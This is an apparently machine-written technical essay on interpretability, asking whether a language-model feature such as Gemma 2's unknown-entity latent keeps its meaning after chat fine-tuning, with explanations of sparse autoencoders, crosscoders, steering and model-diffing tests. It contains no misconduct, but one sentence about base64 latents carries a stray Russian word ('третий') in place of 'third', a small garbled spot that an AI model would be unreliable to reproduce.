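# Whether a Feature Keeps Its Content Through Fine-Tuning When Its Downstream Use Changes

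## Features, dictionaries and the question of content

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal states. In language models, much of their work is a search for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that are active on some inputs and not others. Researchers treat these features as candidates for representing something. Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, and afterward a feature can still be active on the same inputs while the rest of the model responds to it differently. Whether the feature still represents the same thing depends partly on how the model works and partly on what it takes for anything inside a network to represent something.

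*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small language model with a base version, which continues text, and a chat version, which acts as an assistant. The paper identified a feature in the base version that is active on names about which the model can recall nothing, and hardly ever on names it can recall facts about. One of the unknown names is "Wilson Brown", an invented basketball player who serves as the running example here. When the researchers artificially strengthened the same feature in the chat version, the model declined almost every question about unknown players, films, songs and cities, as well as a question about a well-known player. The chat version declines to answer about Wilson Brown even without this intervention. The feature might therefore mean "unfamiliar name", as its activity in the base model suggests, or it might now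 mean "I should not answer".

### Inside a language model

A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, while the other parts work on each position separately. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. The last step turns the residual stream at the final token into probabilities.

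The model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, which differ from text to text. Its weights determine how each layer computes, and they change only in training. When the model processes "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", early layers combine the two names in the residual stream at "Brown". The feature is active there in the middle layers, and attention heads in later layers read facts about the player from that position.

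Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a model into lower layers, which produce activations, and upper layers, which turn those activations into an output. This division helps describe what further training might change. A feature's trigger is which inputs activate it and how strongly, and the lower layers determine this. Its readout is what the upper layers do with it, which researchers measure by the feature's effects on later activations and on outputs. A consumer of the feature is any later part of the model whose behaviour depends on it.

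In pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous quantity of text. This produces the base model. In post-training, they adjust those weights further, using sample conversations and feedback on answers, until the model behaves as an assistant. Gemma 2's developers included examples that encourage refusals so that the model would invent fewer answers, according to the technical report that Ferrando and colleagues quote. Fine-tuning is the broader term for any further training of a pretrained model. It can alter weights anywhere in the model, so there is no guarantee that a feature's trigger or readout will stay the same.

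### Dictionaries

Nobody can read features straight off the residual stream. On the usual hypothesis a model holds more features than its vectors have numbers, so the features' directions overlap, and any one number takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, two-layer network that researchers train to take the mixture apart. It holds a long dictionary of entries, called latents, and it must rebuild each activation vector from the few latents that are active at the time. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs with this encoding step:

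$$a(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector at one layer and one token. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has a column for every latent, and multiplying $x$ by it measures how far $x$ points along each column. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts these readings by a constant amount for each latent. The function JumpReLU then compares each reading with a threshold, $\theta$, which the SAE also learns: a reading below the threshold becomes zero and a reading above it passes through unchanged. With a threshold of 5, a reading of 4 gives 0 and a reading of 9 gives 9. What comes out, $a(x)$, is a list with one activation value per latent, nearly all of them zero. The decoding step rebuilds the vector:

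$$\text{SAE}(x) = a(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent. An active latent adds its decoder direction, multiplied by its activation value, to the reconstruction. Every reconstruction also includes the constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. Training penalises the squared distance between $x$ and its reconstruction, and the number of latents active at once. The dictionaries can be very large. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of an SAE for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which only around 100 are active at a time, for a residual stream of perhaps 10,000 numbers per token.

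Researchers can also use decoder directions to intervene. To strengthen latent $j$, they add a multiple of its decoder direction $d_j$ to the residual stream, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha d_j$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ferrando and colleagues used this method, called steering, to make the chat model decline.

Each latent has two vectors with different roles. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the encoder column to find the input tokens that activate a latent, and the decoder row to find the output tokens that the latent makes more likely. It notes that earlier work usually identified a feature with the decoder row alone. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts latents by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output. But even the decoder row does not record the readout, because the SAE learns it only to rebuild activations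 at one layer. As Bricken, Templeton and colleagues point out in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2023), what later layers do with those activations plays no part in the SAE's training. If post-training changed everything above that layer and nothing below it, an SAE trained there would come out the same.

A latent is also only an estimate of a feature. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same small model. In the dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent was active throughout base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of characters. In the dictionary of 4,096, three latents were active on base64. One was active mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the третий on strings that decode into readable text. A latent can merge features, split them, or point in a slightly different direction from the one the model uses, so two latents can differ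 even when the features they estimate do not.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a variant that can be used to compare a base model with its chat model. It takes both models' activations on the same text and computes from them a single activation value for each latent. It then reconstructs each model's activations separately, using one decoder direction per latent for the base model and another for the chat model. The lengths of a latent's two directions give a first, sometimes misleading, indication of which model has the feature.

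### What "the same feature" can mean

A researcher who reports that the unfamiliar-name feature is the same in Gemma's base and chat models may mean that it is the same direction in both. Ferrando and colleagues relied on this kind of sameness when they took a decoder direction from an SAE for the base model and added it to the chat model's activations. The comparison makes sense because the chat model began as a copy of the base model. One would not expect the same direction to correspond to the same thing in two models that started from different random weights.

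She may mean instead that the trigger is the same, whatever has happened to the direction. Crosscoders are built on this criterion, since each latent has a single activation value for both models while its decoder directions can differ. Lindsey and colleagues draw the same contrast for the layers of a single model. Earlier researchers treated a feature as the same across layers if its direction was the same, whereas in a crosscoder it is the same if it is active on the same data. The choice matters because most features' directions, Lindsey and colleagues found, change substantially from layer to layer even where the feature stays strong.

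Two features can activate on nearly the same inputs but affect the output differently. Bricken and colleagues matched features between two small models that differed only in their random seeds, and found a pair whose activations correlated at 0.98 while their direct effects on the probabilities of output tokens correlated negatively. The negative correlation overstates the difference. Both features fire on an abbreviation for a scientific journal in citations and strongly raise the probability of the full stop that follows, and their effects differ only on tokens that were already implausible. Still, the case shows that researchers have to measure what activates a feature and how it affects the output separately.

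Or she may mean that the feature has the same content, which is to say that it represents the same thing in both models. Directions and triggers can be measured, but content is harder to measure, and the ambiguity of the word "feature" helps to hide this difficulty. The LessWrong post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* criticizes researchers for using the word both for something inside the network and for the property in the world that the network detects. Philosophers call the inner item the vehicle and what it represents the content. In this report, a feature is a vehicle, a latent is an estimate of a feature, and what the feature represents is a separate question.

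### Why a label is not enough

A claim about a feature's content implies when its firing would be wrong. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge grammar, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher explains the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation works only if some state inside BERT represents parts of speech and misrepresented this one. Harding therefore holds that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

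Carrying information is not enough to determine what a feature represents. On the least demanding notion of representation that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, a state represents whatever it carries information about, whether or not that information affects behaviour. A person's heart rate, for example, would represent their excitement. By that measure, the feature in Gemma represents unfamiliar names, and presumably also the odd spellings and scarcity in the training text that go along with them. It could also never be mistaken, because firing on LeBron James would only make the correlation a little weaker.

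*Representation in large language models* (2025) and Chalmers both differ from Harding's list on where error belongs in a theory of content. The paper leaves misrepresentation off its own criteria, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Chalmers treats the possibility of error more as a test that a theory of content must pass than as something that helps settle what a given state represents. Someone who says that a feature represents unfamiliar names is still committed to calling some of its possible firings mistakes.

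A latent's label cannot be the standard for whether its firings are correct, because the label is itself judged by how well it fits those firings. Researchers call this latent the "unknown entity latent", but the name alone does not make a firing on a known entity an error. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude write an explanation of each latent from samples of text where it was active, then use the explanation to predict the latent's activity on new text. The explanation scored lower when the predictions did not match the activity. The same researchers compared a DNA latent with a simple rule of their own, which looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Nearly all the disagreements were DNA sequences that the rule was too strict to catch, and they concluded that the rule was at fault. That may well be right, but to reach that conclusion they also had to look at the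 surrounding text and at how the model's predictions changed when they switched the latent off.

Labels also vary with the method used to produce them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature with descriptions based on its effects on outputs, and reports substantial differences between them. For the Wilson Brown feature, a researcher who examines the inputs will write something like "names the model does not recognise", while one who steers the chat model may well write "declining to answer". Chalmers adds a reason to distrust labels based on outputs. A latent that researchers call "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters, but a system can flatter without having any concept of flattery.

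### The question

Harding ties the correctness of a representation to the task a model performs, and notes that current models are pretrained and tuned with different objectives, which makes it unclear which standard of correctness applies. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and suspected that the finetuned model was using some of the base model's concepts "in a new way". Describing the change this way presupposes that the concepts stayed the same when their use changed, which is the question at issue.

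One answer is that the feature still represents an unfamiliar name, which is what it has always responded to, and that the chat model has learned to do something new with that information. Another is that a feature represents what the model uses it for, so in the chat model it now represents that the question should be declined. Both may be partly right, if what activates the feature determines some of its content and how the model uses it determines the rest. Chalmers reports that theories of mental content increasingly appeal to both.

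The content we assign to the feature affects whether a particular firing counts as a mistake. Ferrando and colleagues list the misspelled "Michael Joordan" among the names on which the latent fires. Suppose a user makes this typo when asking where the player was born, and the chat model declines to answer, although it could have given the right birthplace. If the feature represents that a name is unfamiliar, the firing was correct, since that spelling was rare in the model's training data, and the error occurred in later layers. If it represents that the question should be declined, the firing itself was the mistake. If it represents both, the firing was accurate about the name but wrong about what to do.

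## How to tell that a trigger persisted and a readout shifted

All three verdicts on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" were based on the assumption that the feature fires on the same names in both versions of Gemma and that only its later effects changed. Researchers can test both parts of this assumption, but every measure they have leaves something out, and using some of them requires assuming part of what they are supposed to test.

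### Measuring the trigger

The obvious test is to run the base and chat models on identical text and compare a latent's activation values token by token. If the values at token $t$ are $a^B_t$ in the base model and $a^C_t$ in the chat model, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a^B_t-\bar a^B)(a^C_t-\bar a^C)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a^B_t-\bar a^B)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a^C_t-\bar a^C)^2}}$$

where a bar marks an average over all tokens. Strong firings dominate this number, so a latent could stop responding to many mildly unfamiliar names while $r$ stayed near 1. Correlation also ignores scale. If every value in the chat model were half as large, $r$ would still be 1.

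A second measure compares the sets of tokens on which the latent is active at all, $S_B$ and $S_C$:

$$J = \frac{|S_B \cap S_C|}{|S_B \cup S_C|}$$

If the latent is active on 1,000 tokens in each model and 900 of them are the same, the overlap is 900/1,100, or about 0.82. This measure counts an activation just over the threshold the same as a very strong one, so it can fall sharply when many weak activations drop below the threshold, even if nothing changes on the names that matter.

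Both numbers depend on the text used for the comparison. Ordinary web pages contain little of what a chat model normally processes, such as users' questions wrapped in special markers that separate speakers' turns. If the unfamiliar-name feature had also begun to fire on requests for private information in chats, a comparison on web pages would probably miss it. The post *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* lists as a limitation that it compared models only on the text used to train the base model's SAE. Adding chat-formatted text helps, but differences on that text are harder to interpret because the base model has seen little of it.

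Even a large sample can miss a trigger completely. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* examined Gemma 2 2B latents with no known activating input. It composed prompts from the tokens each latent affects in the output, and these prompts activated 62 percent of those in the residual stream.

Applying the base model's SAE to both models assumes that its encoder can still detect the feature after fine-tuning. If the chat model now writes the feature in another direction, the SAE may miss it, and a trigger that persisted will seem to have disappeared. A crosscoder allows for the new direction, but it computes a single activation value per latent for both models. A shared latent therefore has the same trigger in both by construction, so its activations cannot be evidence that the trigger persisted.

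Still, a crosscoder may tend to leave features with changed triggers out of the shared set. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose features were active together to varying degrees. Features that were seldom active in both models at once became separate latents, each exclusive to one model. This result gives some reason to trust the shared set, but it comes from synthetic data. To check any particular latent, a researcher has to measure its activations in each model separately.

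### Measuring the readout

The quickest way to measure a readout is to multiply the decoder direction by the model's final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, the scores from which the model computes token probabilities. This lists the tokens that the direction would favour if it passed straight to the output, so it leaves out the effects of the layers in between. For example, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in a middle layer that makes a reasoning model backtrack without directly favouring words like "wait". The measure is even weaker for comparing two models, because when the same direction is multiplied by both final matrices, any difference in the results comes from the matrices.

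Interventions take the later layers into account. To remove a latent's contribution, a researcher replaces $x$ with $x - a_j d_j$ on inputs where the latent is active. This tests the feature at its natural strength. But if another feature carries the same information, the later layers may behave as before, making a feature they use appear unused.

Steering also works on inputs where the feature is inactive, but researchers often steer at strengths the model never reaches by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used steering vectors much larger than the models' natural changes in activation, so it compared them with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the vector for a word task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the task's vector had an effect of 0.544,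 while three comparison vectors taken from other structured directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. Testing only the task's vector in Qwen would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to its direction.

Successful steering also leaves some doubt about what the vector does. In another of the paper's experiments, the task stayed the same but the output labels were assigned to different answers. The unedited models followed the new assignments, but part of the steering effect still followed the old ones. Similarly, steering Gemma with the unfamiliar-name direction might make later layers treat a name as unfamiliar, or it might just favour the words that usually begin refusals.

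A finer measure follows the connections from a feature to later features. An attribution graph estimates how much each latent contributes, on a given prompt, to the latents after it and to the output. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, built such graphs for the changes that fine-tuning makes. They studied a mathematics model and the reasoning model trained from it, and concentrated on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token's position separately. In place of each fine-tuned MLP they put the original one with a small sparse network, $T$, beside it, and trained $T$ to supply the difference:

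$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{target}}(x)$$

Every latent in $T$ therefore represents a computation that fine-tuning added. A base-model feature that feeds one of these latents has gained a new downstream use. Hu and colleagues traced the reasoning model's hesitations, such as "wait", to about 5,600 of these latents, or 2.4 percent. Removing them shortened responses by more than half and left accuracy intact on three of four benchmarks.

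This method comes closest to showing a changed readout directly, but it has two gaps. The text that activates an added latent shows what triggers the new computation, but Hu and colleagues caution that it cannot show whether the underlying representation is also new. The method also ignores changes in attention. That mattered little in their pair of models, since the reasoning model showed little sign of reasoning when its MLPs were replaced with the original ones. It could matter a good deal for Wilson Brown, because attention heads read facts about him from the position of his name.

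### What goes in and what comes out

Before interpreting a difference between two models, it helps to know how closely a latent's inputs and outputs match within one model. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compares input-side and output-side descriptions of 100 SAE latents from Gemma 2. It used only descriptions that had passed accuracy tests on both sides, so poor labelling does not explain the disagreements. The two descriptions were similar for 41 latents. For 23, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together. One feature in the paper fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The paper reports no clear relation for the remaining 13 latents.

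The input score in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* is the share of a latent's top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its decoder direction most favours. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises those favoured tokens in the model's predictions. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and scores 0.82 for input and almost 0 for output. A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" scores 0 for input and 0.81 for output. Few latents score high on both. In the two Gemma models tested, high input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

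Latents in the middle layers, where the unfamiliar-name feature sits, tend to get low values on both scores. This doesn't necessarily mean that they have little effect, because both scores depend on a list of favoured tokens, and a feature that works through several later layers may have no informative list. Some latents are easy to describe only by the inputs that activate them, or only by their effect on the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

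Given these results, a researcher who wants to show that the readout shifted has to compare the latent's outputs in the base model with its outputs in the chat model. A difference between its input-side label in the base model and its output-side label in the chat model isn't enough, because the two labels might have differed just as much if both had come from the base model.

### Four combinations

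With separate measures of trigger and readout, there are four possible results for any feature.

| | Readout the same | Readout changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger the same** | The feature fires on unfamiliar names in both models and has the same effects | It fires on unfamiliar names in both, but only in the chat model does it lead to declining |
| **Trigger changed** | It also fires on other inputs in the chat model, with the same effects as before | It fires on different inputs and has different effects |

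This report is about features that keep their trigger but change their readout. When both stay the same, there is no reason to think the content changed. When both change, most people would accept calling the result a new feature, even if it kept the old direction. The theories of content that disagree about the report's case also disagree about a feature with a new trigger and its old effects, but that is not what researchers mean when they say a model uses an old concept in a new way.

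Real features will rarely fit into one cell. A trigger can change somewhat even with a correlation of 0.9, and a readout can gain one consumer while keeping the rest. It is therefore worth checking how much of the trigger persisted before arguing about the content of a feature in the top-right cell.

### Why a rotated direction does not settle it

The angle between a shared crosscoder latent's two decoder directions is an incomplete measure of whether the latent's use has changed. The cosine of this angle is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret a low cosine as "same features, used differently". A two-dimensional example shows what the cosine leaves out.

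Let the feature have activation 1. The base model writes it in the direction $d = (1,0)$, and a later part of the model reads it with the weight vector $w = (2,0)$. The effect on that reader is the product of the two:

$$d \cdot w = 1 \times 2 + 0 \times 0 = 2$$

In case A, the chat model writes the feature as $(0,1)$ and the reader's weights become $(0,2)$. The cosine between the old and new directions is 0, but the effect is still $0 \times 0 + 1 \times 2 = 2$. The reader's weights rotated with the feature's direction, so the feature's use has not changed.

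In case B, the chat model still writes $(1,0)$, so the cosine is 1. But a different reader, whose activity leads the model to decline, had weights $(0,0)$ in the base model and has $(3,0)$ in the chat model, so the feature's effect on declining has gone from 0 to 3.

A rotated direction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a changed use. It can still be evidence of one. If the direction changes from $d$ to $d'$ and a reader from $w$ to $w'$, the change in effect splits into two parts:

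$$w' \cdot d' - w \cdot d = w \cdot (d' - d) + (w' - w) \cdot d'$$

When fine-tuning barely alters the later weights, $w'$ is close to $w$, so the second part nearly vanishes and the rest depends on the rotation. If the reader in case A had kept its weights at $(2,0)$, its response to the feature would have dropped from 2 to 0, while any reader already tuned to $(0,1)$ would have started to respond. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect fine-tuning to cause limited changes because it takes far less computation than pretraining. That is reasonable for a model as a whole, but it doesn't rule out case B, which needs only one new reader.

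The simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues cannot show that a feature's downstream use changed, because it generates only activations and has no later layers that could use the feature differently. They rotated some of the shared features and found that the cosines fell as they do in real models, which they took as support for their interpretation.

### The same intervention in both models

Suppose a researcher removes the unfamiliar-name feature from both models and only the chat model becomes less likely to decline. The readout may have changed, but the later weights could also be unchanged, with some other activity in the chat model now letting the old readout take effect.

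Suppose a reader for declining computes $\max(0,\, 3f + 2g - 4)$ in both models, where $f$ is the activation of the unfamiliar-name feature and $g$ is that of a second feature, active when an assistant is answering a user. In the base model, $f = 1$ and $g = 0$, so the sum is −1 and the reader outputs 0. In the chat model, both are 1, so the reader outputs 1. Setting $f$ to 0 therefore changes the reader's output in the chat model but not in the base model, even though the feature and its reader are the same in both.

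A researcher can separate this from case B by making the same intervention, at matched strength, in both models. If she adds 1 to $f$, the reader in the base model rises from 0 to 2, so the connection was there before fine-tuning. In case B, the base model's reader has weights of zero, so steering won't change its output at any strength. She has to try a range of strengths, because a small addition might leave the sum below the threshold.

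Ward and colleagues followed this design for backtracking. They derived one vector from the base model's activations and another from the reasoning model's, and added each to both models over a range of magnitudes. Only the reasoning model began to backtrack. They also steered it with random noise, the average activation and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step as controls. The controls had smaller effects, but noise alone had some effect on how often the model wrote "Wait", so without controls they would have overstated the effect of the backtracking vectors.

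"Matched strength" is hard to define. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in Gemma 2 2B's chat version than in its base version, so a vector of fixed length is a relatively smaller push in the chat version. Researchers can scale the vector to the typical size of each model's activations, or to the feature's own usual activation in each model. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* instead adjusted the strength until steering changed the next-token probabilities by a fixed overall amount. That works for comparing the kinds of effect that different features have in one model, but between a base and a chat model it would hide any difference in the size of the effect, which is part of what the researcher wants to know.

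Nearby features can also distort the comparison. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering it took to raise a chat model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 refusal-related latents produced that increase, at strengths from 2 to 10 times the decoder direction. Latents with many close neighbours tended to need less steering, although the paper's measure ranks latents and hardly predicts the exact strength required. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one direction also pushes nearby directions, in proportion to their cosine with it. If they are right, and post-training placed a new "decline" feature close to the unfamiliar-name feature, steering the older feature would also activate the new one, but only in the chat model. The new feature's effect would then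 be wrongly attributed to the older one.

A fair comparison also needs many prompts, and the same ones in both models, because a single example can mislead. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering worked on average with all seven types of prompt they tried, but that its effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended.

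Steering can also miss a connection that depends on a second feature. If the reader for declining computed the product $3fg$, then with $g = 0$ no increase in $f$ would reveal the connection. Attention heads can behave like this, since a head carries information from a position only in proportion to the weight it gives that position. In such cases the researcher also has to change the activity around the feature, by moving activity from one model into the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced a way to do this by copying the output of chosen components from a fine-tuned model into the base model as both process the same input. On an entity-tracking task, copying the output of one group of attention heads was enough to raise the base model to the fine-tuned models' performance. The rest of the base model could evidently use the better output without being fine-tuned.

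Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, turned such swaps into a systematic test. He cut each model at a fixed layer and ran all four pairings of early state $U$ and late layers $L$, from the base model $B$ and its fine-tuned descendant $D$. For each pairing he measured $Y(U,L)$, the difference in logit between the token that the descendant prefers and the one that the base model prefers, at the point where the two first disagree. The effect of the new late layers is then

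$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)$$

on the base model's state and on the descendant's own. If the two effects are equal, the new late layers work just as well on the old state. If $\Delta_D$ is larger, they depend on something that the new early layers provide.

For OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the effects on mathematical prompts were 3.43 and 3.28, so the change in the late layers worked without the new early layers. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, however, the new late layers had an average effect of 0.76 on the base model's state and 2.44 on the tuned model's state, so less than a third of the effect survived without the new early layers. Since a rotation of the whole residual stream could produce such a gap, Zhou fitted the best rotation between the two models on half of the prompts and applied it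 to the rest, but the gap hardly changed. These figures describe only single tokens where the models disagree, and a model assembled from two others may behave in ways that neither does.

You also can't tell from a model's behaviour which of these patterns produced it. Zhou also fine-tuned pairs of models to give identical responses in formats such as JSON. One model in each pair was given its formatting instructions in ordinary English and the other in made-up code words. In all six comparisons, the late layers depended more on the new early layers in the model trained on code words.

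Zhou swapped whole states and did not test individual features, but swapping states is easy to combine with adding a feature direction. A researcher could add the unfamiliar-name direction in each of the four pairings of early state and late layers and record how much more often the model declines. If the direction increases refusals with the base model's early state and the chat model's late layers, the readout has changed. If it does so with the chat model's early state and the base model's late layers, the old readout could already produce refusals but needed the chat model's early state to do so. If it does so only when both parts come from the chat model, fine-tuning changed both the readout and the conditions under which it operates, and the feature's new effect depends on both changes.

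## Shared crosscoder features whose directions differ

Tests like these examine one feature at a time, so a researcher first needs to find features whose use may have changed. Crosscoders seem suited to this because some of their latents have sharply different directions in the two models. Researchers at Anthropic have interpreted these latents as old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses differently.

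### How a crosscoder sorts its latents

Let $h^B(x)$ and $h^C(x)$ be the base and chat models' activations at the same token of the same text. The crosscoder computes the activation value of latent $j$ from both:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(e^B_j \cdot h^B(x) + e^C_j \cdot h^C(x) + b_j\right)$$

The vectors $e^B_j$ and $e^C_j$ are the latent's encoder weights for the two models, $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model $m$ with that model's own decoder directions $d^m_j$ and constant vector $c^m$:

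$$\hat h^m(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d^m_j + c^m$$

Training minimises the loss

$$L = \sum_{m} \|h^m(x) - \hat h^m(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d^B_j\| + \|d^C_j\|\right)$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error in both models. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that increases with the sum of the lengths of each active latent's two directions. Adding the lengths pushes short directions to zero. For example, if a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1, the base direction adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, which is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$ or about 1.005, the base direction would add only about 0.005. Because the penalty uses the sum, many latents end up with a direction in only one model.

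Researchers sort latents by relative decoder norm. In the form that Minder and colleagues use, it is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^C_j\| - \|d^B_j\|}{\max(\|d^C_j\|, \|d^B_j\|)}\right)$$

This is 0 for a latent with no direction in the chat model, 1 for a latent with none in the base model, and 0.5 when the lengths are equal. They call latents below 0.1 base-only, those above 0.9 chat-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared. For a shared latent, the cosine

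$$\cos_j = \frac{d^B_j \cdot d^C_j}{\|d^B_j\|\,\|d^C_j\|}$$

measures how far the two directions agree. It means little for the other groups, where one direction has almost no length.

### The misaligned latents

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, which Lindsey and colleagues took to suggest that these latents represent the same concept and perform the same function in both. For a few thousand, less than one percent, the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that these latents were old concepts in a new use, but they had not investigated this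 in depth, and they presented the whole note as preliminary work.

Both conclusions infer a feature's function from its direction. But as in the two-dimensional example, a feature's readers can rotate with it, and a feature can gain a new reader without rotating. The unfamiliar-name feature may well have gained a reader without rotating. Steering with its base-model direction worked in the chat model, so a crosscoder would probably group it with the aligned latents, and a search for latents with low cosine similarity would miss it.

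Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined the crosscoder latents shared between a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of it fine-tuned only to be helpful. The cosine similarities between each latent's directions in the two models peaked near 1, with a broad tail that extended below zero. They interpreted this tail as "same features, used differently". Their simulation showed that a crosscoder can keep track of a feature that has rotated, which supports only the "same features" part of that interpretation.

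In the real models, they found that shared latents with low cosines often fire only in specific contexts and tend to respond to a single token. This makes them weaker evidence that the chat model uses an old concept in a new way. Both models receive the same tokens, so two quite different features, one in each model, will fire at the same positions if they are tied to the same token. For example, the base model might have a feature for the marker that opens the assistant's turn as a rare string of characters, while the chat model might have one that prepares an answer. A crosscoder can use one latent instead of two by treating these as a shared feature with a low cosine. It would then be misleading to say that the chat model had put the old concept to a new use, because the base model's feature might have disappeared or might still exist alongside the new one. A broad latent with a low cosine,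 like one for unfamiliar names, would be better evidence, because two different features are less likely to both fire on the same thousands of names.

Low cosines also appear without fine-tuning. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) separately trained two five-layer language models on the same text: a dense model and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had cosines near zero, and in a modified version some shared latents had cosines near −1. Neither model was fine-tuned from the other, so repurposing of concepts during fine-tuning cannot explain these cosines. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the standard loss overestimates how much two models share when their activations differ substantially.

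That result doesn't transfer directly to a base model and its chat version. Models trained from separate starting points wouldn't be expected to use the same directions, but a chat model starts with all of the base model's directions, so a cosine near zero needs an explanation. Fine-tuning may have repurposed the feature, or it may have rotated the feature's direction while the later layers adjusted to match, or the crosscoder may have paired two unrelated features.

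### A common trigger is partly built in

The phrase "same features" rests on the shared activation value, but one model can supply most of that value. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, use an encoder that makes this easy to see, because it computes a separate reading for each model and then averages them:

$$u_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(u^B_j + u^C_j\right), \qquad u^B_j = e^B_j \cdot h^B(x), \qquad u^C_j = e^C_j \cdot h^C(x)$$

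Suppose a latent must reach 4 to count as active, and on some name the base model's reading is 8 and the chat model's is 2. The average is 5, so the latent counts as active for both models, even though the chat model's reading alone is below 4.

The decoder then has to make the best of this shared value, and the result can look like a rotation. Suppose that a latent has activation 1 on 100 tokens. In the base model, all 100 tokens carry the feature, written as $(1,0)$. In the chat model, only 60 of them do, and the other 40 carry a different feature, written as $(0,2)$. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty and all other latents, the chat direction that minimises the squared error is the average of what the chat model writes:

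$$d^C = 0.6 \times (1,0) + 0.4 \times (0,2) = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

This vector has length 1, so the relative norm is 0.5 and the latent counts as fully shared. Its cosine with the base direction is 0.6. A researcher might report that the chat model uses a shared feature differently, when the old feature actually kept its direction but stopped firing on 40 percent of the inputs that used to trigger it. A crosscoder with enough latents could represent the two features separately, but real crosscoders never have enough for everything in a model.

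A researcher can check this by encoding each model's activations alone. For a crosscoder like that of Kassem and colleagues, she can apply the activation threshold to $u^B_j$ and $u^C_j$ separately on the same text, then compare the two sets of firings with the correlation and overlap measures from the previous section. For a crosscoder that adds the contributions instead of averaging them, she can double one model's contribution and leave out the other's, which gives the value the latent would have if both models made the same contribution.

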